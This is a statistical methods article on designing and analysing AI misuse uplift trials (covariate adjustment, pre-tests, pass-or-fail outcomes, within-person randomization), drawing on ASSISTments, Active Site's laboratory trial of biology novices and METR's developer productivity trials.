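These gains are about as large as the formula implies. In tests on students outside the experiments, the predictions explained 18% of the variance in completion, which should improve precision as much as adding 23% more students. The practical effect was modest. At the 5% level, 38 of the 227 comparisons were significant without adjustment and 41 were significant with ReLOOP+.

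Most uplift trials are smaller than the experiments in the main analysis, which excluded any comparison with fewer than 56 students in either condition. Evidence on small samples comes from 4,318 estimates for subgroups, some with as few as ten students per condition. ReLOOP's standard error was larger than the unadjusted one in about 11% of these. Every loss of precision equivalent to losing more than 10% of the sample occurred in a subgroup of fewer than 80 students, as did nearly all of the largest gains. Some of this spread must be noise, because standard errors are hard to estimate from a few dozen people. For a 60-person trial, the average gain is probably similar, but any single result is much less predictable.

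Misuse researchers have no comparable archive. A developer that repeats the same task for each new AI model could still use earlier participants' results to predict those of current participants, even if the two groups differ. Sales and colleagues tested this approach by training their predictions only on students whose first names suggested they were male, and the predictions still made estimates for the other students more precise. With a few dozen past participants, though, a developer could fit only a very simple statistical model.

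LOOP is related to cross-fitting, in which researchers split the sample into parts, train a model on one part, use it to make predictions for another, and then swap. Without the split, a flexible model can fit the noise in the results it is meant to adjust. The usual methods assume that participants' assignments are independent. But in a trial with exactly 30 people per arm, the first 59 assignments determine the sixtieth, and stratification makes the dependence stronger. *Conditional cross-fitting for unbiased machine-learning-assisted covariate adjustment in randomized experiments* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) solves this by choosing the split so that, given the split, assignments in one part are independent of those in the other. Precision is best when each participant has the same chance of treatment in either part. Researchers who stratify and then adjust with machine learning need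 a method that handles this dependence.

### Freedman's objection and Lin's reply

The ANCOVA model assumes that the AI adds the same number of points for everyone and that final scores rise in a straight line with pre-test scores, but randomization guarantees neither. Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, showed that when these assumptions fail, the adjusted estimate can be biased, although the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. Adjustment can also reduce precision, and the usual standard errors can be too large or too small, even in big samples.

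In one of Freedman's examples, six people are assigned to three treatments, with one person each in A and B and four in C. Everyone would score two points higher with C than with A, but the regression estimates an average difference of only 0.7 points across all 30 possible assignments. Freedman recommended that researchers report the plain averages first and explain any regression result that differs from them. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) also urges caution about regression and recommends methods that rely on randomization alone.

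Lin replied that in sufficiently large samples these problems are small or easy to fix. The main remedy is to give each arm its own slope:

**Final score = constant + uplift × arm + b × (pre-test − average) + c × arm × (pre-test − average) + error**

The slope relating final scores to pre-test scores is b without AI and b + c with it. The average subtracted from each pre-test score is taken over all participants. Without this subtraction, the uplift term would be the estimated uplift for someone who scored zero on the pre-test. Lin proved that with separate slopes for the two groups, adjustment cannot reduce precision in large samples, even if the true relationship is not a straight line. For valid confidence intervals, he recommends "sandwich" standard errors, which do not assume that scores vary equally around the line for everyone.

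Lin illustrates the problem with slopes of 10 in one arm and 2 in the other. If the arms are equal in size, a shared slope of about 6 adjusts one arm's average too little and the other's too much, and the two errors cancel. The errors no longer cancel if the first arm is nine times as large as the second. If the first arm's pre-test average then differs from the overall average by one point, the correct adjustment is 28 points, but a shared slope gives 92. In a simulation with 1,000 people, three-quarters in one arm and slopes in opposite directions, the standard error was 0.093 without adjustment, 0.171 with a shared slope and 0.080 with separate slopes.

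Freedman's results also show that, in large samples, a shared slope does no harm in a trial with two equal arms. His warning applies more to uplift trials with unequal arms or several models, where a shared slope lets data from one model's users affect the comparison between other arms. Separate slopes solve this if the arms are big enough. Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial had only six people in its internet-only arm. A slope estimated from six people is nearly useless, so plain averages are safer in trials that small.

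Bai and colleagues present Lin's method as a special case of a broader approach, in which researchers can predict the outcome with something other than a straight line. LOOP follows the same logic.

### When AI replaces prior knowledge

The slopes may well differ between the arms of an uplift trial. Without AI, someone who does not know the standard method for a task may never find it, so prior knowledge matters a lot. If a chatbot supplies the method on request, that knowledge matters less and the slope in the AI arm is flatter. The slope in the AI arm could also be steeper, since a knowledgeable user may ask better questions and notice more of the model's mistakes.

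A flatter slope reduces the benefit of the pre-test. Clifton and colleagues list an equal correlation in both arms among the assumptions behind the factor 1 − ρ². If the correlation in the 60-person example is 0.6 without AI but only 0.2 with it, and the arms have equal sizes and variances, the gain depends on the average correlation, 0.4. The variance then falls by 16%, rather than the 36% expected with a correlation of 0.6 in both arms, and the minimum detectable effect is 1.33 points instead of 1.16. Planners who take ρ from a trial without AI may therefore overestimate the benefit of the pre-test.

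The difference between the slopes also shows who benefits. With these correlations, participants score 1.2 points higher for each standard deviation of prior knowledge without AI, and 0.4 points higher with it, so uplift is 0.8 points larger for someone one standard deviation below average than for an average participant. But 60 people are too few to establish this. The standard error of the difference between slopes would be about 0.46, so an estimate of 0.8 would not be significant.

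### Extra covariates and the choice of model

Estimating each covariate's slope from the data adds a little noise. In a trial with N participants, if k covariates are roughly normally distributed and each has the same slope in every arm, this multiplies the variance of the estimated uplift by (N − 3)/(N − k − 3). Adjustment improves precision only if the covariates explain enough of the variation in outcomes to more than offset this increase.

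| Participants | Penalty for 1 covariate | Penalty for 5 covariates | Correlation at which one covariate breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 42% | 0.24 |
| 60 | 2% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 150 | 1% | 4% | 0.08 |

Adjusting for a covariate that doesn't predict the outcome loses about as much precision as removing one participant. A trial of 60 people can easily adjust for one good pre-test, but not for a long questionnaire about education, hobbies and computer use. Fitting separate slopes for the treatment and control groups doubles the number of slopes to estimate. In the 33 ASSISTments experiments, ANCOVA performed about as well as LOOP when it adjusted only for the outside prediction. When it also adjusted for all the standard covariates, it sometimes did worse than no adjustment, and in one experiment the lost precision was equivalent to losing about 15% of the sample. Lin adds that sandwich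 standard errors can be much too small in small samples, so researchers should use the versions with a small-sample correction.

A long list of covariates also gives researchers more chances to find a result they like, so the risk of a false positive rises above 5%, as it does with multiple tests. In a misuse trial, a developer might prefer the statistical model that makes the uplift look small.

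To avoid choosing an adjustment for the result it gives, analysts can write down the covariates, the form of the regression and how they will handle missing scores before anyone sees the outcomes, and publish the unadjusted difference alongside the adjusted one. Lin calls the unadjusted difference the "hands above the table" estimate, because nobody can have obtained it by trying different models. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that analysts can revise a model as often as they like if they use only data from people outside the experiment. If they also take the slope from outside data, the estimate is exactly unbiased even in a tiny trial.

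### What makes a pre-test useful

The most important quality of a baseline measure is similarity to the outcome task. In the ASSISTments data, students' records on recent assignments explained 16% of the variance in completion, while counts of their daily actions on the platform explained less than 5%. For an uplift trial, the closest match is usually a short practical exercise that participants do with the internet but without AI. A closed-book quiz is a weaker match because it partly measures recall of facts that participants in either arm could look up.

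Reliability, the share of the variance in test scores that reflects stable differences between people, matters nearly as much. The variance reduction from adjustment is proportional to the pre-test's reliability. If a perfectly reliable pre-test would reduce the variance by 36%, one with a reliability of 0.7 reduces it by 25%. Doubling the length of that test with similar questions would raise its reliability to 0.82 and the reduction to about 30%. In a randomized trial, an unreliable pre-test gives a less precise estimate than a reliable one would, but it does not bias the estimate, because the measurement errors are unrelated to which arm participants are assigned to.

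A test that separates experts from novices may not separate novices from each other. On a 20-question test with four options per question, people who guess every answer score 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. That variation is due to chance, so it does not predict their later performance. Even a good test is less useful when participants are alike. If the correlation between pre-test and outcome is 0.6 in a mixed group, it falls to about 0.35 in a group whose pre-test scores are half as spread out, and the reduction in variance falls from 36% to 12%. Sales and colleagues found this effect when they grouped students by predicted completion. Adjusting for the same prediction gave no benefit over the unadjusted comparison within the high group and very little within the low group. A pre-test for novices therefore needs easy and medium questions on general skills, such as following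 a written procedure or finding a fault in a set of instructions.

Participants should take the pre-test before assignment, or at least before anyone knows their arm. People who learn that they will not get the AI may stop trying, and people who already have it may practice with it. If early access raised the AI arm's pre-test average by one point, adjusting with a slope of 0.6 would remove 0.6 points of real uplift from the estimate. A test taken months in advance avoids this problem but may predict final scores less well.

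### When the test changes the participants

A pre-test can teach people something or direct their attention to what matters. Both arms take it, so the comparison remains fair, but the measured uplift applies to people who have taken a pre-test, and real attackers have not. The questions might narrow the gap between arms by giving unaided participants useful search terms, or widen it by showing participants with AI what to ask the model.

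The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design in 1949 that can detect such effects. Researchers randomize people to four groups, so that half of each arm takes the pre-test and half does not. Invented scores show how to read the results:

| | With AI | Without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pre-test | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| No pre-test | 5.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Here the pre-test raised unaided scores by 0.9 points and AI-assisted scores by only 0.3, so it reduced the measured uplift by 0.6. If everyone had taken the pre-test, the measured uplift would have been 1.0 points, instead of the 1.6 for people who start without that preparation.

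The four-group design needs many participants. With 60 people, or 15 per group, the difference between the two uplifts has a standard error of about 1.03 points without adjustment, twice that of the overall uplift. Detecting a one-point difference between the uplifts with 80% power would take about 500 people. Half the participants also have no pre-test score to adjust for. If pre-test and post-test scores have a correlation of 0.6, adjustment reduces the variance of the overall uplift by about 22% instead of 36%, even with the best weighting of the two halves.

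Most misuse trials will have to limit the problem rather than measure it. Researchers can test the same skills on an unrelated topic, leave a gap before the main task and withhold the correct answers. An unrelated topic also avoids giving participants hazardous information. Existing scores are better still, such as those in the ASSISTments logs, which come from ordinary homework. Trials that screen candidates with a skills test already have a score for everyone they admit, although rejecting low scorers narrows the range of scores.

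## Active Site's laboratory trial: adjustment when few participants succeed

Covariate adjustment works best on graded scores, but many misuse trials measure whether participants can complete a dangerous task at all. If the task is hard, nearly everyone fails. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, Active Site's eight-week study of 153 novices. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials. They had safety training but no protocols, so they had to work out which methods and supplies they needed.

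The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which together model the process of building a virus. Nine people completed all three, 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). On cell culture, the first core task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

### Planned and actual success rates

The researchers had used pilot simulations to choose the trial's size. They expected AI to raise the success rate on the core tasks from 18.8% to 40.4%, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power to detect that difference.

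| Outcome | Planned, without AI | Planned, with AI | Actual, without AI | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for unaided cell culture was nearly right, but those for the other two core tasks were far too high, and anyone who failed either of them failed the main outcome. Outside forecasters also predicted too much success. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts, whose median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

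With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect smaller effects. The researchers later calculated its power to detect different odds ratios. An odds ratio here is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have meant a success rate of about 12% with AI, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, or about 17%. Detecting an odds ratio of 2 with 80% power would take about 630 people. According to a co-author's post for the evaluation group METR, the trial of 153 people cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though most of the costs were fixed.

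The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, which excludes both the 21.6-point increase in the plan and the 15-point increase that forecasters expected. The result is much less informative about the relative effect, since the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change such a result; in this trial, two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead.

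The main analysis did not adjust for anything. The researchers randomized people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions, but only to ensure there were enough workstations. They used Fisher's exact test and found that 76% of random reshufflings of the nine successes would give the AI arm at least as many as it had.

For cell culture, the same one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.059, just short of significance. The researchers had originally registered a z-test, which relies on a large-sample approximation, but replaced it before unblinding because some outcomes had so few successes. The approximation is reasonable for cell culture, where 95 people succeeded, and a z-test without a continuity correction would have given about 0.042. Which side of 0.05 the result falls on therefore depends on the choice of test and shouldn't be given much weight.

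### What the available covariates predicted

The researchers also looked for characteristics that predicted success, but only for cell culture, because the later tasks had too few successes. The odds ratios below show how much the odds of success changed with each standard deviation increase in a characteristic, across both arms.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | When measured |
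|---|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 1.02 | 0.72 to 1.43 | Probably the fifth session |
| Prior AI experience | 1.05 | 0.75 to 1.48 | Probably the fifth session |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.91 | 1.24 to 2.94 | End of the trial |
| YouTube searches | 1.45 | 0.96 to 2.18 | During the trial |

Adjusting for biology experience would have added almost no statistical power. Even if the true odds ratio were 1.43, the top of the interval, experience would explain only about 3% of the variance in cell-culture success.

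The trial does not show that experience is unimportant in a laboratory, because its eligibility rule removed most of the variation that the experience survey could have picked up. Only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques were admitted. On the 30-point survey, 84% of participants scored 10 or less and the average was below 5. About half of those points came from pipetting. On the six-point cell-culture part, the average was around 0.5 and the median was zero.

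Nonverbal reasoning varied much more. Scores on a standard pattern-matching test had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points, compared with 15 in the general population. In the internet arm, each additional standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of success (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.11 to 3.44). The odds ratio in the AI arm was similar (1.84, with an interval that just included 1), so there is no sign that reasoning mattered less for people with AI.

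If the researchers had given this test before randomization, and it had predicted success equally well, it would have explained about 8% of the variance in cell-culture success. Adjusting for it would have increased statistical power by as much as adding about 14 participants. That gain is modest, but it would have taken little extra effort, since everyone already attended four hours of training in AI use before randomization.

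### Covariates measured after assignment

The researchers gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, and only 127 people took it. The trial's diagram shows the "baseline" surveys at the fifth session, after several laboratory sessions in which half of the participants had used AI. The arms may already have diverged by then. The median time to pass the first task, pipetting, was about two days with AI and three without.

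The US drug regulator's guidance *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (FDA, 2023) defines baseline covariates as information collected before randomization. It repeats an international guideline's warning against adjusting for anything measured later, because the treatment could have affected it.

Such an adjustment removes some of the AI's real effect, and it can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose each arm has 50 able participants, 80% of whom eventually succeed, and 50 less able ones, 40% of whom succeed. AI makes no difference to final success, but it helps people pass an easy test in the first week. Without AI, 40 able and 10 less able participants pass that test; with AI, 50 able and 30 less able participants do.

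| | Final success without AI | Final success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the early test | 36 of 50 (72%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Failed the early test | 24 of 50 (48%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The unadjusted comparison correctly shows no effect. But AI appears to lower success by 7 points among people who passed the early test and by 8 points among people who failed it. An early pass is weaker evidence of ability when someone had AI's help, so each row compares a weaker group with AI to a stronger group without it. Averaging the two rows gives a spurious adjusted effect of about −7 points.

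The seriousness of the problem depends on what the researchers measured. Eight weeks with a chatbot probably has little effect on people's ability to match patterns, but it could affect how hard they try on a test at the end of a frustrating summer. People who had succeeded in the laboratory may also have tried harder. The 26 people without a score are a bigger worry, because AI could influence who stays in the trial. Survey questions about whether AI is useful are an especially poor covariate at the fifth session, because only one arm has been using it for the tasks. Education and age are safer, even if participants are asked about them late.

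Restricting the analysis to people who attended at least 35 sessions has the same weakness. In that group, 79.7% of people with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Each arm had 64 such people, which is somewhat reassuring, but different kinds of people may have stayed in each, so the comparison of everyone randomized deserves more weight.

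### Adjusting a pass-or-fail outcome

When the outcome is pass or fail, analysts usually adjust for covariates with logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of success. Adding a covariate to this model changes what the odds ratio means, a complication that ANCOVA does not have.

In a trial of 60 people, half of whom score high on a pre-test, random assignment could by chance put 20 of the 30 high scorers in the AI arm.

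| | Success with AI | Success without AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pre-test scores | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4.0 |
| Low pre-test scores | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 5.4 |

The raw difference of 40 points is too large, because the AI arm had more of the strong participants. A logistic regression on arm and pre-test group gives an odds ratio of 4, the value within each group. To turn this into a difference in success rates, analysts can use standardization, also known as G-computation:

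1. Fit the logistic regression to everyone's results.
2. Use it to predict each person's probability of success with AI, whichever arm they were in, and average the predictions.
3. Do the same for success without AI.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

Here the model predicts that with AI, the 30 high scorers would succeed 80% of the time and the 30 low scorers 50%, for an average of 65%. Without AI, the predictions are 50% and 20%, for an average of 35%. The standardized uplift is therefore 30 percentage points.

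Success rates of 65% and 35% imply an odds ratio of 3.4, although the odds ratio is 4 in both groups. This gap would remain in a trial of a million people, so it is not a result of the unlucky assignment. The percentage for a mixed population is an average of the percentages in its groups, but odds ratios do not average this way. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. In the FDA's example, a hypothetical drug has an odds ratio of 8.0 in each of two equal groups of patients and 4.8 in the two combined.

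Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, urge researchers not to use "adjusted" and "conditional" as synonyms. The odds ratios of 3.4 and 4 are both adjusted for the pre-test, but only the 4 is conditional, meaning that it compares people with the same pre-test result. Confusing the two terms can make adjustment look more powerful than it is. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for mental health researchers, explains that adding a covariate to a logistic regression makes the estimated effect larger but does not narrow the confidence interval. Two uplift trials could therefore report different odds ratios only because one adjusted for a skills test and the other did not.

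Differences and ratios of success rates avoid this problem. The difference is also easier to use in misuse research, because it gives the number of extra successes per hundred people who try.

In a large randomized trial, standardization estimates uplift correctly on average even if the logistic model is wrong, though the estimate may be less precise. Standardization is riskier in small trials with many covariates. Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026), in *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials*, simulated trials of 200 people with 40 covariates. The estimated effects stayed close to the truth on average, but the usual standard errors were too small, which would produce too many false positives.

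### Why nine successes leave little to adjust

For graded scores, a pre-test with a correlation of ρ with the outcome reduces the variance by a share ρ². Hammerschmied, Stock and Schnuerch (2026), in *Quantifying and Calibrating Precision Gain From Covariate Adjustment in Clinical Trials*, derive the equivalent for pass-or-fail outcomes. Let p be a person's probability of success given the covariate, and μ the average success rate. Within one arm, the share of the variance that the covariate explains is:

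**Share explained = variance of p / [μ(1 − μ)]**

When success is rare, p is close to zero for nearly everyone, so it varies little. A covariate with an odds ratio large enough to be useful at a 62% success rate therefore adds very little precision at 6%. The table applies the formula to Active Site's overall success rates, treating the two arms as alike.

| Hypothetical covariate | Variance removed, cell culture (62% succeed) | Variance removed, all core tasks (6% succeed) |
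|---|---|---|
| As predictive as the reasoning test (odds ratio 1.91) | 8% | 3% |
| Upper half contains as many of the successes as possible | 61% | 6% |

The second row describes an implausibly good test. For the core tasks, all nine successes would have to come from the top half of scorers. Even then, only about 12% of the roughly 76 people in that half would succeed, and nobody could predict which ones. To reduce the variance by 35%, the test would have to identify a group of just 23 people that included all nine who succeeded.

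Adjusting for a covariate as predictive as the reasoning test would have helped about as much as adding four participants, minus the precision lost in estimating its slope. It would have raised the trial's power to detect an odds ratio of 2 from 36% to roughly 37%.

Adjustment could also have led to a problem called separation. If a group of 28 participants had contained none of the nine successes, the logistic regression estimate of that group's effect would have been negative and infinitely large. With nine successes among 153 people, there is about a 15% chance of this even if group membership is irrelevant. Some methods keep the estimates finite by pulling them towards zero, but Alene and colleagues note that this can bias the estimated uplift. The FDA accepts unadjusted analyses, and Active Site's choice of one was sensible for this trial's main outcome.

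Hammerschmied and colleagues also show that adjusting for a strong covariate can add no precision even when success is common. With arms of equal size, the precision gained in estimating a difference in success rates depends on how much the sum of a person's two success probabilities, with and without treatment, varies between people. In their example, a characteristic multiplied the odds of the outcome by 27 in one arm and divided them by 27 in the other, so the sum hardly varied and adjustment gained nothing. Such a complete reversal is unlikely in an AI trial, because skill would have to help participants in one arm as much as it hurt them in the other.

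### Counting partial progress

A better way to gain precision in such a trial is to grade participants' performance instead of recording only whether they passed. If success depends on a normally distributed underlying score and 6% of people pass, recording only who passed keeps about a quarter of the score's information for detecting a small uplift. The results of 153 novices marked pass or fail would then provide about as much information as graded scores from 38, a loss that no realistic covariate could make up.

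For a finer measure, Active Site split four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but the steps are not independent, because the same people contribute to every step and anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. A regression on the furthest step reached gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI users tended to get further.

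Steps are useful only if they are recorded accurately. For one planning step, the trial counted 56 AI users who had asked for the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 33 had used the right ones in their final attempt. Many had requested several options, only some of which were correct.

### Pooling the five tasks

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one model, after seeing that the separate results were weak. Across the tasks there were 279 successes, compared with nine for the main outcome. The model is a Bayesian logistic regression, which has roughly this form for each person on each task:

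**Log-odds of success = ease of the task + effect of AI on that task + skill of the person**

The model assumes that the AI's effects on the five tasks are related, so it pulls each estimate towards their average, most strongly where there is the least data. For the core tasks, the raw results favored the internet arm, with a ratio of success rates of 0.79. The model's estimate was 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) because it also draws on the other results, most of which favored AI.

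The researchers then used the model to predict AI's effect on a new task of the same general kind. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit from mid-2025 AI models. But the trial was not set up to estimate the effect on a typical task. Someone trying to build a virus needs to complete every step, and the prediction depends on how well the five chosen tasks represent the rest.

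The "skill" term, or person effect, accounts for some people doing better on everything. Without it, five results from one person would count as if they came from five people, and the interval would be too narrow. The researchers had assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success on two of the core tasks. If every pair of the five tasks had that correlation and all five were equally difficult, each person's results would carry about as much information as two independent results.

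Person effects do not remove differences in skill from the comparison between arms. The model estimates skill from the same results it uses to estimate the AI's effect, and nobody worked in both conditions. If the AI arm happened to contain more skilled people, the model could not separate their skill from the benefit of AI.

Models that included person effects were much better at predicting held-out results, even among people who attended nearly every session, which shows that participants differed in ways worth measuring. Some of this reflects the rules, since participants could attempt the third core task only after succeeding at cell culture. But some of it probably reflects stable differences that the experience survey missed. The first task, pipetting, was short and practical, and everyone had to attempt it before moving on. If the researchers had run it before assigning participants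 to groups, with no AI for anyone, it could have served as a pre-test for cell culture and for the graded measures of progress.

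## METR's developer trials: randomizing tasks within each person

When each person does some tasks with AI and others without it, differences in skill between people cancel out. METR used this design to test whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. Its first trial produced a surprising result with only 16 people. Its second had problems because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

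### The gain from comparing people with themselves

In the simplest version, each of N participants does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Let each score have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the same person's two scores. The difference between the two scores then has variance σ² + σ² − 2rσ², or 2σ²(1 − r). Averaging over N people gives 2σ²(1 − r)/N. A parallel design with the same number of people has a variance of 4σ²/N, so:

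**Variance compared with a parallel design = (1 − r)/2**

The 2 in the denominator reflects the doubled number of scores, since 60 people now produce 120. The factor 1 − r comes from canceling the stable differences between people. At a correlation of 0.6, the variance is a fifth of the parallel design's, and the minimum detectable effect in the 60-person example falls from 1.45 points to 0.65.

| Correlation between a person's two scores | Variance compared with a parallel design | Minimum detectable effect with 60 people | Parallel trial with the same precision |
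|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.02 points | 120 people |
| 0.3 | 35% | 0.86 points | 171 people |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.72 points | 240 people |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.65 points | 300 people |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.46 points | 600 people |

A parallel trial with a pre-test also requires two pieces of work from each person, but it gains much less power than a trial in which each person works in both conditions. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.6, analysis of covariance leaves 64% of the variance, and a parallel trial would need 192 people with pre-test scores to match 60 who work in both conditions. The gap is large, although the comparison is a little unfair to the parallel trial because a pre-test is usually shorter than the main task.

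For misuse research, the appeal is greatest where suitable people are scarce, as they are in trials of experts.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the researchers randomly assigned each task, with equal probability, to allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

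The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, taking about two hours per task. They recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes requested by reviewers. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) later reported the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

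The result comes from developers who knew their code extremely well, using the AI tools of February to June 2025. Their projects averaged more than a million lines, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might already have helped in smaller or less familiar projects, and that better models could reverse the result even in this setting.

### Forecasts as a covariate

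Before each coin flip, developers forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it. The main analysis used the second forecast as a measure of difficulty:

**log(time) = constant + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error**

"AI" is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 otherwise. Taking the logarithm of time turns the effect into a percentage, so a 10-minute delay counts for more on a 20-minute fix than on a five-hour one. The estimated percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

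Developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times for tasks done without it. If the correlation is similar on the logarithmic scale, adjusting for the forecast removes about 35% of the variance, which improves precision about as much as adding roughly 130 tasks to the 246. The developers were too optimistic about AI, but this doesn't undermine the adjustment because they made each forecast before the task was randomly assigned.

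Without the adjustment, simple averages gave a slowdown of 34%, considerably larger than the adjusted estimate, because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be somewhat harder. Their forecasts averaged 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the other tasks, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). The researchers found a slowdown with every estimator they tried, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the adjustment.

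A useful covariate in this design describes the task as well as the person. Randomizing within each developer already splits each person's tasks between the two conditions, and most of the remaining noise comes from differences in task difficulty. The researchers left out indicators for individual developers because these explained very little once the forecasts were in the model. In a misuse trial, novices might make poor forecasts for unfamiliar tasks. If everyone attempts the same tasks, an indicator for each task can account for its average difficulty without any forecasts.

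### More tasks or more people

With many tasks per person, two sources of variation limit precision. Noise from task to task has standard deviation σ_ε, and the true uplift from AI varies from person to person with standard deviation σ_τ.

Suppose each of N people does K tasks, half of them with AI. The average of K/2 tasks has a noise variance of 2σ_ε²/K. Subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances and gives 4σ_ε²/K. The person's own departure from the average uplift adds σ_τ². Averaging over N people then gives:

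**Variance of the estimated uplift = (σ_τ² + 4σ_ε²/K)/N**

An example with 16 people and 15 tasks each is close to METR's trial. The published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, which for 246 tasks means that σ_ε is about 0.6. Tasks therefore commonly take 1.8 times as long as forecast, or a little over half as long. The value of σ_τ is harder to know. If we assume it is 0.2, the ratio of time with AI to time without it is about 20% higher or lower for a developer one standard deviation from the average than for the typical developer. The variance is then (0.04 + 4 × 0.36/15)/16, or 0.0085.

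| People | Tasks each | Variance | Standard error | Minimum detectable slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.0250 | 0.158 | 56% |
| 16 | 15 | 0.0085 | 0.092 | 29% |
| 16 | 30 | 0.0055 | 0.074 | 23% |
| 16 | 60 | 0.0040 | 0.063 | 19% |
| 16 | Unlimited | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 15% |
| 32 | 15 | 0.0043 | 0.065 | 20% |

However many tasks the 16 people do, the variance cannot fall below σ_τ²/N, which is 0.0025 here. Doubling the number of people helps almost as much as quadrupling the number of tasks. For a fixed total number of tasks, it is always more precise to spread them over more people, though each new recruit also has to be found, vetted and trained. (With so few people, the true minimum detectable effects are slightly larger than the table's.)

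The floor matters only for claims about people outside the trial. If the question is how AI affected these particular 16 developers, their individual uplifts are not a random sample from a larger group, and σ_τ² drops out. METR's main interval applies only to these developers. It treats the tasks as the units because the researchers had not picked the developers at random. When the researchers resampled developers first and then tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. Misuse trials are nearly always run to learn about people who did not take part, so their analysts should include the variation between people.

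The number of tasks per developer in METR's trial also varied widely, from two to 28. Because the regression pools tasks, developers with more tasks get more weight, so in calculating the floor, the 16 developers are equivalent to about 14 who contributed equally.

The results for individual developers don't measure σ_τ directly either. The trial's estimates showed a slowdown for 75% of the developers, but with 15 tasks, one person's estimate has a standard error of about 0.31. A developer whom AI did not affect could therefore easily appear 45% faster or 80% slower. In the example above, the individual estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with only 0.2 for the true uplifts. Comparisons by experience can be just as fragile. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, but after publication a second developer reported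 having had more than 100 hours before the trial, and adding that person's tasks brought the estimate to roughly zero.

Splitting each developer's tasks evenly between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed would make individual estimates less noisy. The researchers first randomized in blocks to achieve this, but developers' task lists were too short, so they switched to coin flips after 25 tasks. One developer ended up with nine AI-allowed tasks and two AI-disallowed tasks, which made the noise variance of that person's estimate two-thirds higher than it would be with a six–five split. The trial as a whole lost very little precision, because a split of 136 and 110 tasks is nearly as precise as 123 and 123.

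### What the design takes for granted

The comparison is fair only if the tasks are the same whether or not AI is allowed, so METR made developers define each task before the coin flip. Earlier studies of programmers at work had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those counts without getting more work done, for example by writing wordier code. The time taken to complete a task defined in advance is much harder to distort.

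A task can still grow after it is assigned. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.16), and some said using AI had led them to do extra work. But developers who noticed this extra scope slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if it explained the slowdown.

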